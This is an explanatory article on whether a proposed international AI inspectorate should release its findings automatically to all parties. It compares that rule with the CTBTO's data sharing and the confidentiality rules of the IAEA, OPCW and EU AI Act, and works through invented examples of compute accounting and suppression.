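# Automatic release of an AI inspectorate's findings to all parties as a safeguard against suppression

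## What an AI inspectorate would report, and where a finding can be suppressed

An AI inspectorate is a proposed international body that would check whether states and companies comply with an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. As of December 2026, no such body exists. Proposals for one often borrow from arms control, where inspectors and sensors give each government some assurance that its rivals are complying. As in arms control, an inspectorate may find something that a powerful member state wants to keep quiet, and that state may be able to suppress, delay or weaken the finding. One suggested safeguard is automatic release, a rule that data or findings go out without a decision by the head of the body or a vote of its members. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna shares data from its monitoring stations with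 its member states in a similar way.

### International arrangements in December 2026

The nearest existing arrangements fall well short of an inspectorate. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating with each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The two match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The Greek news site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the channel had no start date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

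An incident channel carries only what governments choose to send. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He added that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

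Later news reports describe further intentions to cooperate on AI but no arrangements for inspection. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. After the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The article also quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported more generally that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep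 humans in charge of military AI*. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November, but WGCU, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), could find no content, timetable or method of application for them.

In September, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It does not set up international inspection.

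The United Nations has a scientific panel that gathers evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments meet to talk. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recounts that at the General Assembly in September, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, and that more than 30 countries backed a declaration urging states to explore whether AI needs a new institution. The Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce rules among the open questions.

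### What the inspectorate would collect

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an inspection authority for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Regroup Playbook argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for AI because people can easily copy software, modify it and send it across borders.

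Researchers on verification, the checking of compliance with an agreement, mostly propose to answer this objection by monitoring hardware. Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, describes computing power as physically traceable and harder to duplicate or hide than code or data, and says a few manufacturers supply much of the equipment. This makes inspection conceivable, but Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, and would need about five years of serious effort to be able to. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may learn to spread one training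 run (the long computation that produces a model) over many sites, in which case inspectors would have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, distinguishes checking the uses of computing power that a party declares from searching for uses that it hides. Taken together, the main proposals would have the inspectorate hold five kinds of record.

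| Output | What it would contain | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Number, type and location of AI chips at each site, with the servers, memory and networking equipment around them | Shows how much computing power a party has |
| Power and network records | Readings from power meters; data that devices called network taps intercept between chips | Tests whether the chips did what the operator declared |
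| Training records | Logs of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, with saved snapshots of the work | Lets a checker re-run parts of a job and compare |
| Evaluation results | A model's scores on agreed tests, with evidence that the tested model is the one in use | Shows whether a model has a dangerous capability |
| Inspectors' notes | Chip counts, camera records, interviews with staff, refusals of access | Ties the other records to a real place and real people |

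Whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies would supply more information, and Baker and colleagues count each as a separate layer of verification. A government that hands over intelligence would probably attach conditions to its use, so the inspectorate could not pass it on as freely as its own meter readings.

Much of this material would start out confidential. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes non-public hardware inventory reports, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities submit to the IAEA. She considers them hard to implement for now because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

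### Data, findings and judgements

An invented case helps separate the things a release rule might cover. Suppose an agreement caps any training run at 10²⁵ operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform, unless the parties approve a larger one. A company in a powerful member state has declared a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, those chips can supply 48 million chip-hours. The company's training records account for 18 million, which the inspectorate confirms by re-running samples of the work. The other 30 million are unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the unexplained time is enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the cap.

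Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. It usually helps the operator by showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Here it shows only that a violation was possible. To conclude that a training run took place, the analysts also need power-meter records showing that the chips were under heavy load throughout, and network-tap records showing the dense traffic between chips that large training runs require. Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts could tell one kind of work from another by power readings alone when the operator is trying to deceive them.

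The meter readings, intercepted traffic and register entries are raw monitoring data, meaning records that no one has yet interpreted. A technical finding is the inspectorate's statement of what those data show, for instance that the site ran one undeclared training job of roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Deciding whether a party broke the agreement is a separate step, the compliance judgement, which depends on matters that meters don't record, such as whether the parties had approved the run or whether an exemption applied.

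Release can also mean either equal distribution or publication, and both can be automatic. Equal distribution gives all parties the same data or findings at the same time, as when sixty governments receive a file at noon but journalists do not. Publication makes the data or findings available to anyone, including researchers and the press.

### Six stages at which a finding can stop

In this example, the inspectorate has a director, a technical staff and a council of member states. The finding goes through six stages: collection at the data centre, transmission, analysis, drafting, release and a decision by governments.

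Collecting evidence depends on the inspected state and the company. They could refuse inspectors entry, disconnect a meter, leave chips off the register or move the run to an undeclared site. They could also feed the system false data. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that report their own location with a secret digital key, and point out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Employees who know about the run may fear their own government, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways of protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. A release rule doesn't help at this stage because there is nothing yet to release. However, Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. Inspectors could then report the refusal even if they never saw the chips.

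The records must then get from the site to headquarters. The host government could cut or slow the connection, the operator could alter files before they leave, and an official at headquarters could receive them and tell no one. A rule that sends raw monitoring data to every party as it arrives would prevent the official from withholding it. All the parties would also notice if a feed stopped, though they could not tell what had happened at the site. Such a rule is difficult to apply to AI. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that all sides have checked, where software examines sensitive material without exposing it. Under a design like that, the raw records might never reach headquarters, let alone other governments.

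A suppressor can interfere with the analysis without touching the data. The director could give the case to two people instead of ten, or keep asking for one more test. A large contributor could hint that its next budget payment is in doubt. Analysts could also choose a convenient assumption and defend it by citing real uncertainty, because Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently chips can run a given job among the unsolved research problems. This would not help much in the invented case, where the chips would have to run at less than a quarter of the assumed speed to bring the total under the cap. Had the estimate been 1.2 × 10²⁵, a modest change of assumption would have been enough. Routine can also delay a finding. The IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, according to Krawec, and an AI inspectorate on the same timetable could leave a finding in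 the queue for months without anyone acting improperly. If the parties already hold the raw data, those with enough expertise can do the calculations themselves, but a rule that covers only technical findings does not give them the data to do so.

A finding can be weakened when a numerical result is written up for a report. Senior officials, or the inspected state if it has a right to comment on drafts, could replace "one undeclared training job" with "an inconsistency in site records, which the secretariat continues to discuss with the operator". The second version contains nothing false, but it omits the undeclared job. A rule that releases only final reports would promptly send this weaker text to all parties. To guard against such edits, the rule has to cover what the analysts write before anyone changes it.

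Automatic release most directly addresses suppression at the release stage. Without it, the director can hold the report back, the council can vote to withhold it, or the inspected state can object that it contains trade or military secrets. An automatic release rule takes that decision away from all three, but it also gives a determined government more reason to interfere earlier, while the finding is still a draft or a disputed calculation.

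The member states on the council still decide whether the run broke the agreement and what should follow. A powerful state can call in favours, block a vote if it has a veto, or carry on regardless. No release rule can prevent this, but it can affect what the other governments know when they vote and how easily they can later claim that they did not know.

There are three main positions on who should receive the inspectorate's material. Supporters of equal distribution want all parties to receive the data or technical findings at the same time, so that no single government or official can suppress them. Supporters of confidentiality want the inspectorate to withhold its material until its governing body decides otherwise, because they believe states and companies will not open their data centres to a body that passes on what it sees. A third group would give full access only to the United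 States and China, as the two leading AI powers, and less to the other parties.

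## The case for giving all parties the data at once

Supporters of automatic release argue that it protects the head of the inspectorate as well as the findings. A threat to the budget or an offer of support for a second term might sway a head who chooses when a report goes out. Neither would achieve anything once every party has automatically received the material, because the head has nothing left to withhold and can say so.

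International bodies more often rely on promises of independence. Article II of the test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, says the Director-General and staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any Government" and obliges states not to try to influence them. But under the same article, member states appoint the Director-General for a four-year term that can be renewed once, so a Director-General in a first term has reason to avoid offending them. A promise of independence fails if the person who made it gives in to pressure, whereas automatic release would still work, provided it really does happen without that person's help.

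A powerful state that saw a finding a week before everyone else could use that time to press for another round of analysis, seek support from its allies or prepare an explanation. Simultaneous release removes that advantage. It also stops the inspectorate's head from giving a damaging report to a favoured government first, a protection that an inspected state might value.

In the invented data-centre case, the host government could still dispute the estimate of the undeclared job, but it would be arguing with governments that had the same figures.

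### How suppression weakens reassurance

If most states comply, an inspectorate will usually find nothing wrong. Much of its value therefore lies in reassuring governments when it reports no violations. Suppression weakens that reassurance even when nobody has broken the agreement.

A hypothetical example shows how much a government can learn from silence under automatic release. Before an inspection, the other governments put the chance that a certain state is violating the agreement at 10%. The inspectorate detects 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 such cases, inspectors would detect 80 of the 100 violations and miss 20. Automatic release would send all 80 findings to every government, leaving 920 cases with no reported violation, including the 20 missed ones. A government that hears nothing can therefore lower its estimate from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%.

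If someone suppresses 75% of the detections, only 20 findings go out. The 60 suppressed detections add to the 20 violations that the inspectors missed, so 80 of the 980 silent cases are violations. Silence then lowers the estimate only to about 8.2%, and the other governments have learned very little from the inspections.

In general, if p is the prior chance of a violation, d the detection rate and s the share of detections that someone suppresses, the chance of a violation after silence is:

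p × [1 − d(1 − s)] ÷ [1 − p × d(1 − s)]

Detection and suppression enter the formula only through d(1 − s), the share of violations that the parties hear about. In the example, suppression cuts that share from 80% to 20%, so the inspectorate becomes only as reassuring as one that catches one violation in five and reports them all. Better sensors would hardly help. If the inspectors caught every violation but three quarters of their findings were still suppressed, silence would leave the estimate at 7.7%.

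Outside governments also have to guess the value of s, because they cannot count findings they never see. If they suspect that 75% disappear, silence will only lower their estimate to 8.2%, even if the head of the inspectorate has never suppressed anything. A powerful state that complies with the agreement then has no good way to clear itself of suspicion. This may be the most useful argument to put to such a state, since it gives even the government most likely to suppress findings a reason to accept automatic release.

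The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the inspectorate wrongly reported a violation in 5% of the compliant cases, it would issue 45 false findings alongside the 80 true ones, so 36% of its findings would accuse a compliant state. The chance of a violation when the inspectorate reported none would barely change, at 2.3%, but automatic release would send every false accusation to all parties.

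The calculation also holds the violator's behaviour fixed. A state that could no longer stop a finding at release might interfere earlier instead. If that reduced the detection rate from 80% to 20%, the estimate after silence would again be 8.2%, and the rule would have gained nothing. But the rule could also deter cheating, because a government has more reason to comply when its chance of exposure is 80% instead of 20%.

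### From the monitoring station to the national data centre

The CTBTO's monitoring network is the main working example of equal distribution. A preparatory commission of the signatories runs it provisionally because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force. By August 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Only 35 of the 44 states whose ratification is required had ratified it.

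The process begins at the stations of the International Monitoring System (IMS). The system is to have 321 stations, and the commission had installed 301 of them by the end of June 2025. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency pressure waves in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for radioactive gases. Host states own and operate the stations under the authority of the organisation's Technical Secretariat. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously, while 120 auxiliary ones send data on request from Vienna.

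The readings travel to Vienna over a dedicated network of satellite and ground links, either directly or through the host country's data centre, and must arrive within seconds. Staff in the CTBTO's Operations Centre monitor the incoming streams and investigate any gap. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* says the causes of gaps include technical faults, power cuts and rodents chewing through cables.

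Software at the International Data Centre (IDC) detects signals in each station's data, then works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. The IDC sends the results to governments before any analyst has reviewed them and again afterwards.

| Product | Timing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First event list | 1 hour after the event | Automatic processing of primary seismic and hydroacoustic data |
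| Second event list | 4 hours after the event | Adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data |
| Third event list | 6 hours after the event | Adds data that arrived later |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within 2 days of the event | Analysts check and correct the automatic results |
| Automatic Radionuclide Report | At least 2 days after radioactive material reaches a station | Automatic processing of the air sample |
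| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after sample collection | Experts review the sample data |

This schedule limits what anyone in Vienna could hide. Governments receive the third automatic list more than a day before the analysts' bulletin is due. If an event on that list were missing from the bulletin, any government that compared the two would notice. The omission alone would prove nothing, since analysts are supposed to remove the software's mistakes, but a government could check the raw data to see whether the removal was justified.

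The early lists cannot establish whether a nuclear test took place, because seismic and acoustic signals can show where and when an explosion happened but do not reliably show that it was nuclear. Analysts need radioactive particles or gas to confirm that, and these may take days or weeks to drift to a station. The analysts then use weather data to trace the air back to places where the material could have originated.

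The data go last to the national data centre, a state's own office for receiving and analysing them. It is usually an existing institution such as an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. Authorised users can get the finished bulletins, the raw readings or both through a secure account. The preparatory commission's secretariat reports that it shared data on North Korea's six announced nuclear tests with the signatories in near real time.

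### What the treaty promises, and who judges

Article IV of the treaty gives all parties an "equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial capabilities. It requires the Technical Secretariat to make available "all data, both raw and processed, and any reporting products", and to give every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". The Director-General therefore has no general power to decide which governments may see a seismic record.

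Paragraph 20 of the treaty's Protocol, as published on the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* page, provides for "automatic and regular forwarding" of the IDC's products to a party, along with any raw data the party requests. Governments can also search the archive, and both services are free. But a state has to set up an account and choose what it wants, so a government that never requests the raw data won't receive them, even though it is entitled to them.

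The Protocol also separates analysis from judgement. The IDC locates each event and estimates its size and depth. It then applies standard criteria to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, such as earthquakes, and scores how well each event meets those criteria. This work is "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain with the states, and the IDC does not judge compliance.

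This division supports the case for automatic release, because a body that never declares a violation has no verdict for a powerful state to suppress. Staff can routinely release an event's location and magnitude without deciding whether to accuse anyone. The drawback is that governments may interpret the same records differently and disagree for years, as the United States and China have over alleged testing at China's Lop Nur site.

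Access has limits even among governments. The treaty's duty to share information is subject to the protection of confidential information about civil and military activities. Each party must also keep confidential any information it receives in confidence, and may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty.

On-site inspections are less automatic than the sensor network. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve each one. After the inspection, according to the treaty text on the CTBTO website, the Director-General shows the draft report to the inspected state. The state has 48 hours to comment and to identify information that it considers irrelevant and wants kept within the Secretariat. The Director-General must consider the state's proposed changes and adopt them "wherever possible". The report goes to all parties only after these steps,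 with the state's comments attached.

So the test-ban treaty removes the head's discretion over sensor data but leaves some in place for inspectors' reports. That difference matters for AI because an AI inspectorate would collect most of its evidence inside data centres, where its work would be more like an on-site inspection than seismic monitoring. A seismometer picks up waves that have already crossed a border, and it reveals little about the country that hosts it. The treaty's procedure for inspectors' reports is also untried in a real case, because no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

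### How negotiators arrived at equal access

Governments negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. Some, led by Sweden, Egypt and Brazil, wanted the IAEA to run the verification system. The United States and China strongly opposed this, and the negotiators eventually agreed on a separate organisation, also in Vienna.

Equal access became important largely because of an argument about intelligence. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed history by a disarmament research group, describes a long dispute over "national technical means", the satellites, sensors and intercepts that individual states use to watch one another. The United States and Russia wanted to supplement the shared network with this intelligence. They and many European states argued that a cheat could calculate the shared network's chances of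 detecting an explosion and design a test to evade detection, but could not make the same calculation for secret national systems.

China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had such systems, so most parties would never see the evidence behind an accusation. They also feared that the treaty would legitimise espionage. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that reliance on national intelligence would put most parties in "an extremely unequal position". China and Pakistan proposed adding satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors to the international network, where all parties could use the results. Most delegations were unwilling to pay for dedicated satellites.

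The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker". American officials worried that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable if they could not use their own information. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the final talks, wrote a compromise that China eventually accepted, which lets a state request an inspection using its own technical information if it obtained it in a way consistent with international law. The shared network has no satellites or pulse sensors, although the parties can add them later.

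The Acronym Institute expected data from the shared network to carry more immediate weight in a request for an inspection, because many states would see them as more objective and could examine them themselves. Another main disagreement was over how much analysis the IDC should provide. The final Protocol gives the IDC a large analytical role, including special studies on request, but leaves the final judgment to the states.

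This history only partly supports the argument that equal access guards against an inspectorate head who is pressured to suppress findings. The states that pushed hardest for equal access feared dependence on American and Russian intelligence more than they feared a captured Director-General, though the arrangement they obtained happens to protect against both. Governments also may not take the same sides over AI. China demanded equality in 1996, when it was relatively weak in satellite surveillance, but in an AI agreement it would be one of the two states with the most to reveal.

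### Why each station signs its data

Equal access to the data is of little use if a government can plausibly say that someone altered it. In the test-ban network, the state under suspicion may own the station that recorded the evidence, and the readings may pass through its national data centre on the way to Vienna. Another state that wants to frame a rival also has a motive to forge records.

Encrypting the data would make tampering difficult, but the host could not read what a foreign-designed instrument was sending out of its territory and might suspect spying. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent much of his career on this problem. According to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024), he developed many authentication protocols for nuclear arms treaties, and Lund University called him "the father of authentication"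 when it gave him an honorary doctorate in 1991.

Simmons set out his solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He assumed that the host and the monitoring state distrust each other and that both would cheat if they could. His design links two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it supplied. No participant has to accept data it cannot read, and nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the participants conspire. An outside arbiter can also verify that the data are genuine.

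The simplest form of authentication uses one secret key that the sender and the recipient share. The station combines the key with its readings to calculate a short code, and sends the readings and the code together. The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key. If someone has changed a reading in transit, the two codes will not match. The readings stay legible, so the host can see what the station is sending.

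Authenticating data with a shared secret key works for two parties that trust each other, but it fails in a treaty with many members because anyone who can check a code can also make one. If all 187 signatories held the key to a station in Russia, any of them could invent a reading from that station and attach a valid code. Russia could also dismiss a genuine record of an explosion as another state's forgery, and nobody could prove otherwise.

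Each station digitally signs its readings with a private key that never leaves the station, and every party can hold the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the readings, but not to make a new signature. As long as the private key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the record came from that station and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't hide the readings, so the host can still read them.

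For this reason another Sandia report, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key authentication for agreements with many parties and at all critical monitoring stations. The parties also need a trustworthy way to create and hand out the keys, as Craft pointed out in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. If an official in Vienna could replace a station's public key with a false one, forged readings would pass the check. The CTBTO's network now uses digital signatures together with satellite time stamps. In a poster for a CTBTO conference, Mukhortova compares shared keys and signatures for protecting readings that inspectors would take on site.

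Simmons worked out what the host, the monitor and third parties each need from a monitoring system. But other researchers invented public-key signatures, and his 1988 design of linked channels is more elaborate than a single signature from a station, so it would be an overstatement to call the IMS's signatures his invention. He also found that the host may not be able to read everything. With some methods, a sender can hide a secret message inside the authentication code, which looks to the host like a random number.

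Signatures also cannot show that a sensor was measuring what it should have been, or force a station to transmit. Several Russian stations stopped transmitting after an explosion in 2019. For an AI inspectorate, a power meter or network tap could sign its readings as a seismometer does, and each party could then check that neither the operator nor the inspectorate's staff had changed them. This protection would depend on keeping the private key inside the device, and the operator being monitored would have physical access to it. Operators could also make cryptographic commitments to records that they are not ready to hand over.

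### Access for governments but not the public

CTBTO data go to states, and the public has no general right to them. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes between information that international organisations publish, information they share only with members and information they guard closely. It gives the IMS's seismic and radionuclide data as an example of the second kind.

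Researchers can obtain some of the data through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre. According to the CTBTO's *vDec* page, an organisation must propose a scientific project, which the CTBTO reviews, and then sign a confidentiality contract. It receives only the data that the project needs, for a limited period and area, and may name at most three people to request them. The researchers may publish their results but may not publish the raw data or pass them on.

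The policy behind the scheme excludes the material that would matter most in a dispute. Under the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, researchers do not receive IDC products for specific verification cases, or the bulletins in which the IDC has screened out events that look natural or non-nuclear. They must send the Secretariat an advance copy of any publication, which counts as approved if the Secretariat does not object within five working days. The Secretariat checks that the text is limited to scientific achievements, so a contracted researcher could not easily use the data to accuse a government of a secret test.

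Equal distribution to states therefore guards against suppression by an official or one powerful member. It does much less if the governments agree to stay quiet. A large membership makes such an agreement difficult, because any single party can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, the other state then has 48 hours to reply, and the Council must inform all the remaining parties of both the request and the answer. Journalists and independent scientists cannot make these requests, although they can use seismic records from stations outside the IMS.

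Outsiders would find it harder to check an AI inspectorate's findings than the CTBTO's. Earthquake institutes worldwide would record a large underground explosion whether or not the CTBTO shared its data. A training run inside a data centre leaves no comparable public trace, except perhaps its electricity use and what satellites can see of the building. If governments kept the inspectorate's data to themselves, outsiders would have little evidence to contradict them.

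### States that cannot analyse the data

Equal access also helps only governments that can make sense of what they receive. In mid-2025, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states could log in to the CTBTO's system, according to its Background Document. Another 34 signatories, nearly one in five, had no access, and some of the 153 made only limited use of theirs.

The CTBTO has tried to close the gap with training and equipment. It gives national data centres a software package called "NDC in a box" for receiving and analysing IMS data and combining them with readings from local stations. Since 1999 it has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators. In 2022 it launched a further programme, described on its *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* page, to help states open accounts and designate national data centres. The programme also installs computer systems in least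 developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Recipients include Myanmar, Honduras and Algeria. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money.

Under the Protocol, a state without analysts can also ask the IDC for expert help in identifying the source of an event, free of charge if the effort is reasonable. The result counts as the requesting state's own product, but all the parties can see it, so a small country could prompt an analysis that a larger one would rather avoid. However, the IDC's staff do the work, and they answer to the Director-General. A state that relies on their help is again exposed to any pressure on the Director-General, which equal access to raw data was supposed to bypass. A state with its own programmers is better placed, because the IDC must on request disclose its methods of analysis and install software that the state supplies.

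How serious the gap is depends on what the rule is for. A handful of capable governments examining the data and speaking up may be enough to prevent suppression. Suppose, as another invented example, that each capable government has a 30% chance of spotting a violation and raising it publicly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 66% with three governments and about 97% with ten. In practice the governments would not act independently, since the violator's allies might all stay silent, so it matters that the capable states do not all belong to one alliance. Adding a tenth government also helps more if it has no reason to protect the accused.

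The gap matters more if the purpose is to let every party reach its own judgement, as it is under the test-ban treaty. A government without analysts will have to rely on another government's conclusion. It can use the raw data to seek a second opinion, but it may have no way to choose between two competent experts who disagree.

Many states would probably find the data harder to use for AI than for nuclear tests. The CTBTO could build on earthquake institutes and radiation agencies that many countries already had. Few governments employ people who could tell from power readings and traffic between chips what kind of job was running. A state would also need suitable chips to check a training record by re-running part of the work, and the agreement exists partly because those chips are concentrated in a few countries. To make its data useful to every party, an AI inspectorate would have to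 budget from the start for training analysts and sharing computing power, or arrange for groups of smaller states to run joint analysis centres.

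## The case for keeping findings confidential

Opponents of automatic release argue that it would leave an AI inspectorate with very little information to share. Governments and companies admit inspectors on the understanding that what they reveal will stay inside the inspectorate, and intelligence services share tips on the same terms. If findings went to every party, including rivals, states would negotiate narrower inspections, companies would hand over as little as the agreement allowed, and intelligence services would stop sharing tips.

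Companies have reason to want findings kept confidential, since a chip register or training log could show competitors how large a company's next model will be. Krawec suggests that AI developers might be more willing to take part if the hardware inventories she proposes stayed confidential. An inspectorate that keeps a finding confidential can also still publish it later, whereas it cannot undo a release to sixty governments.

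Confidentiality also leaves time to correct mistakes. In the earlier example with a 5% false-alarm rate, more than a third of the findings were against compliant states. If the inspectorate could question the operator first, it could resolve some of these cases before anyone else saw an accusation. A government that had broken the rules through carelessness could also fix the problem without having to defend itself in public.

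The earlier formula can show how much losing intelligence tips would matter. Suppose the inspectorate's own instruments detect 50% of violations, and tips lead it to 60% of the rest, for a total of 80%. If automatic release ended the tips, the inspectorate would detect only 50% of violations, but the parties would hear about every one it detected. A confidential inspectorate would still detect 80%, so the parties would hear about more violations than under automatic release as long as officials suppressed fewer than 37.5% of the findings. At the 75% suppression rate used earlier, the parties would hear about only 20% of violations, and automatic release would be better even without any tips. The choice therefore depends on how much information automatic release would drive away and how many findings officials would otherwise suppress, and nobody knows either number for AI.

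### What the IAEA passes on

The IAEA's confidentiality rules for most states come from *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, its 1972 template for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 obliges the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. As an exception, it may share information with the Board of Governors, its 35-state governing body, and with staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the Board decides so and the states concerned agree. Article 5 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains the same promise.

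Member states therefore have no general right to the measurements that inspectors take in another country. The inspected state receives the results of its own inspections, and the Board receives conclusions. Once a year the Director General sends the Board a restricted report on safeguards in all states, and the agency publishes only a summary statement of it. In contested cases such as Iran, the Director General also sends the Board separate restricted reports, usually shortly before its quarterly meetings, and the Board can make them public.

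The IAEA's founding statute has a stricter rule for violations. Inspectors must report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it must inform all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Release is therefore mandatory, but only after the Board has judged compliance. Under the same rule, the council in the invented data-centre case would receive the finding about the undeclared training job, but the other parties would have no right to hear of it until the council had ruled against the state.

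An accused state's rivals still see the IAEA's confidential findings. The United States, Russia and China all have seats on the agency's Board of Governors, so a restricted report about an ally of one reaches the other two. An AI inspectorate with a similarly mixed council could keep its findings from the public and still make them hard for one government to suppress. A council dominated by the accused state's allies would offer much less protection.

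Secrecy can also make governments suspicious of the inspectorate's methods. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, reported that specialists had spent a decade restructuring the IAEA's safeguards system without explaining the changes to member states. The agency was drawing on a wider range of information about each country, and in 2012 Russia led demands that it explain how it would use that information. Members could not check whether the staff were treating all countries alike.

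### Chemical plants and AI companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties more information than the IAEA gives its members. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers the handling of information, the conduct of staff, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections and breaches of confidentiality. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, must routinely give every party the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying, including other states' declarations and general reports on the results of verification. The parties must protect what they receive in confidence. The OPCW can release other information if the state concerned expressly consents, and it can release confidential material through procedures that the parties have approved.

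OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If an employee leaks a secret, the OPCW is not liable, so a chemical company could not recover its losses from it. An AI developer whose training methods are worth billions of dollars might want stronger guarantees. The secrecy rules can also hide disputes among inspectors. For example, much of the argument over the OPCW's report on the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, became public only through leaked documents.

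The convention also lets states limit what inspectors see. In a challenge inspection, which one party can demand at another's site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden is relevant. Chemical inspectors can often do without the computers, because they can take samples and examine pipes and tanks. In a data centre, most of the evidence is on the computers, so an AI agreement that copied this rule word for word would let the operator log off the machines the inspectors had come to examine.

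Article 78 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, already protects information that European authorities obtain about AI systems. It covers trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests and the conduct of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must secure this data and delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate protection.

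| Rules | Who routinely receives information | How it can go further |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The inspected state, staff who need it and, where necessary, the Board | The Board reports violations it has found to all members and the UN |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All parties receive declarations and general reports on verification | The state concerned consents, or the OPCW follows procedures the parties have approved |
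| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and others applying the law | Authorities exchange information, issue warnings or share it with foreign regulators under agreements |

The chemical rules come closest to a compromise because they distribute some material equally and require every recipient to keep it confidential. But that duty is harder to enforce when nearly 200 governments hold the same file. Article 78's duty to delete data would create a different problem for an AI inspectorate, which might need old records to show that someone had later altered a finding.

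### The disclosure dilemma

An intelligence service often knows about a violation before inspectors do, but it may be unable to say so without revealing how it knows. Suppose a source inside the company in the invented case tells a foreign government about the undeclared training run. If the government publishes the details, the company can work out which few employees knew them. The source may go to prison, and the government will learn nothing more. The government could avoid this by staying silent, but then the violation would continue.

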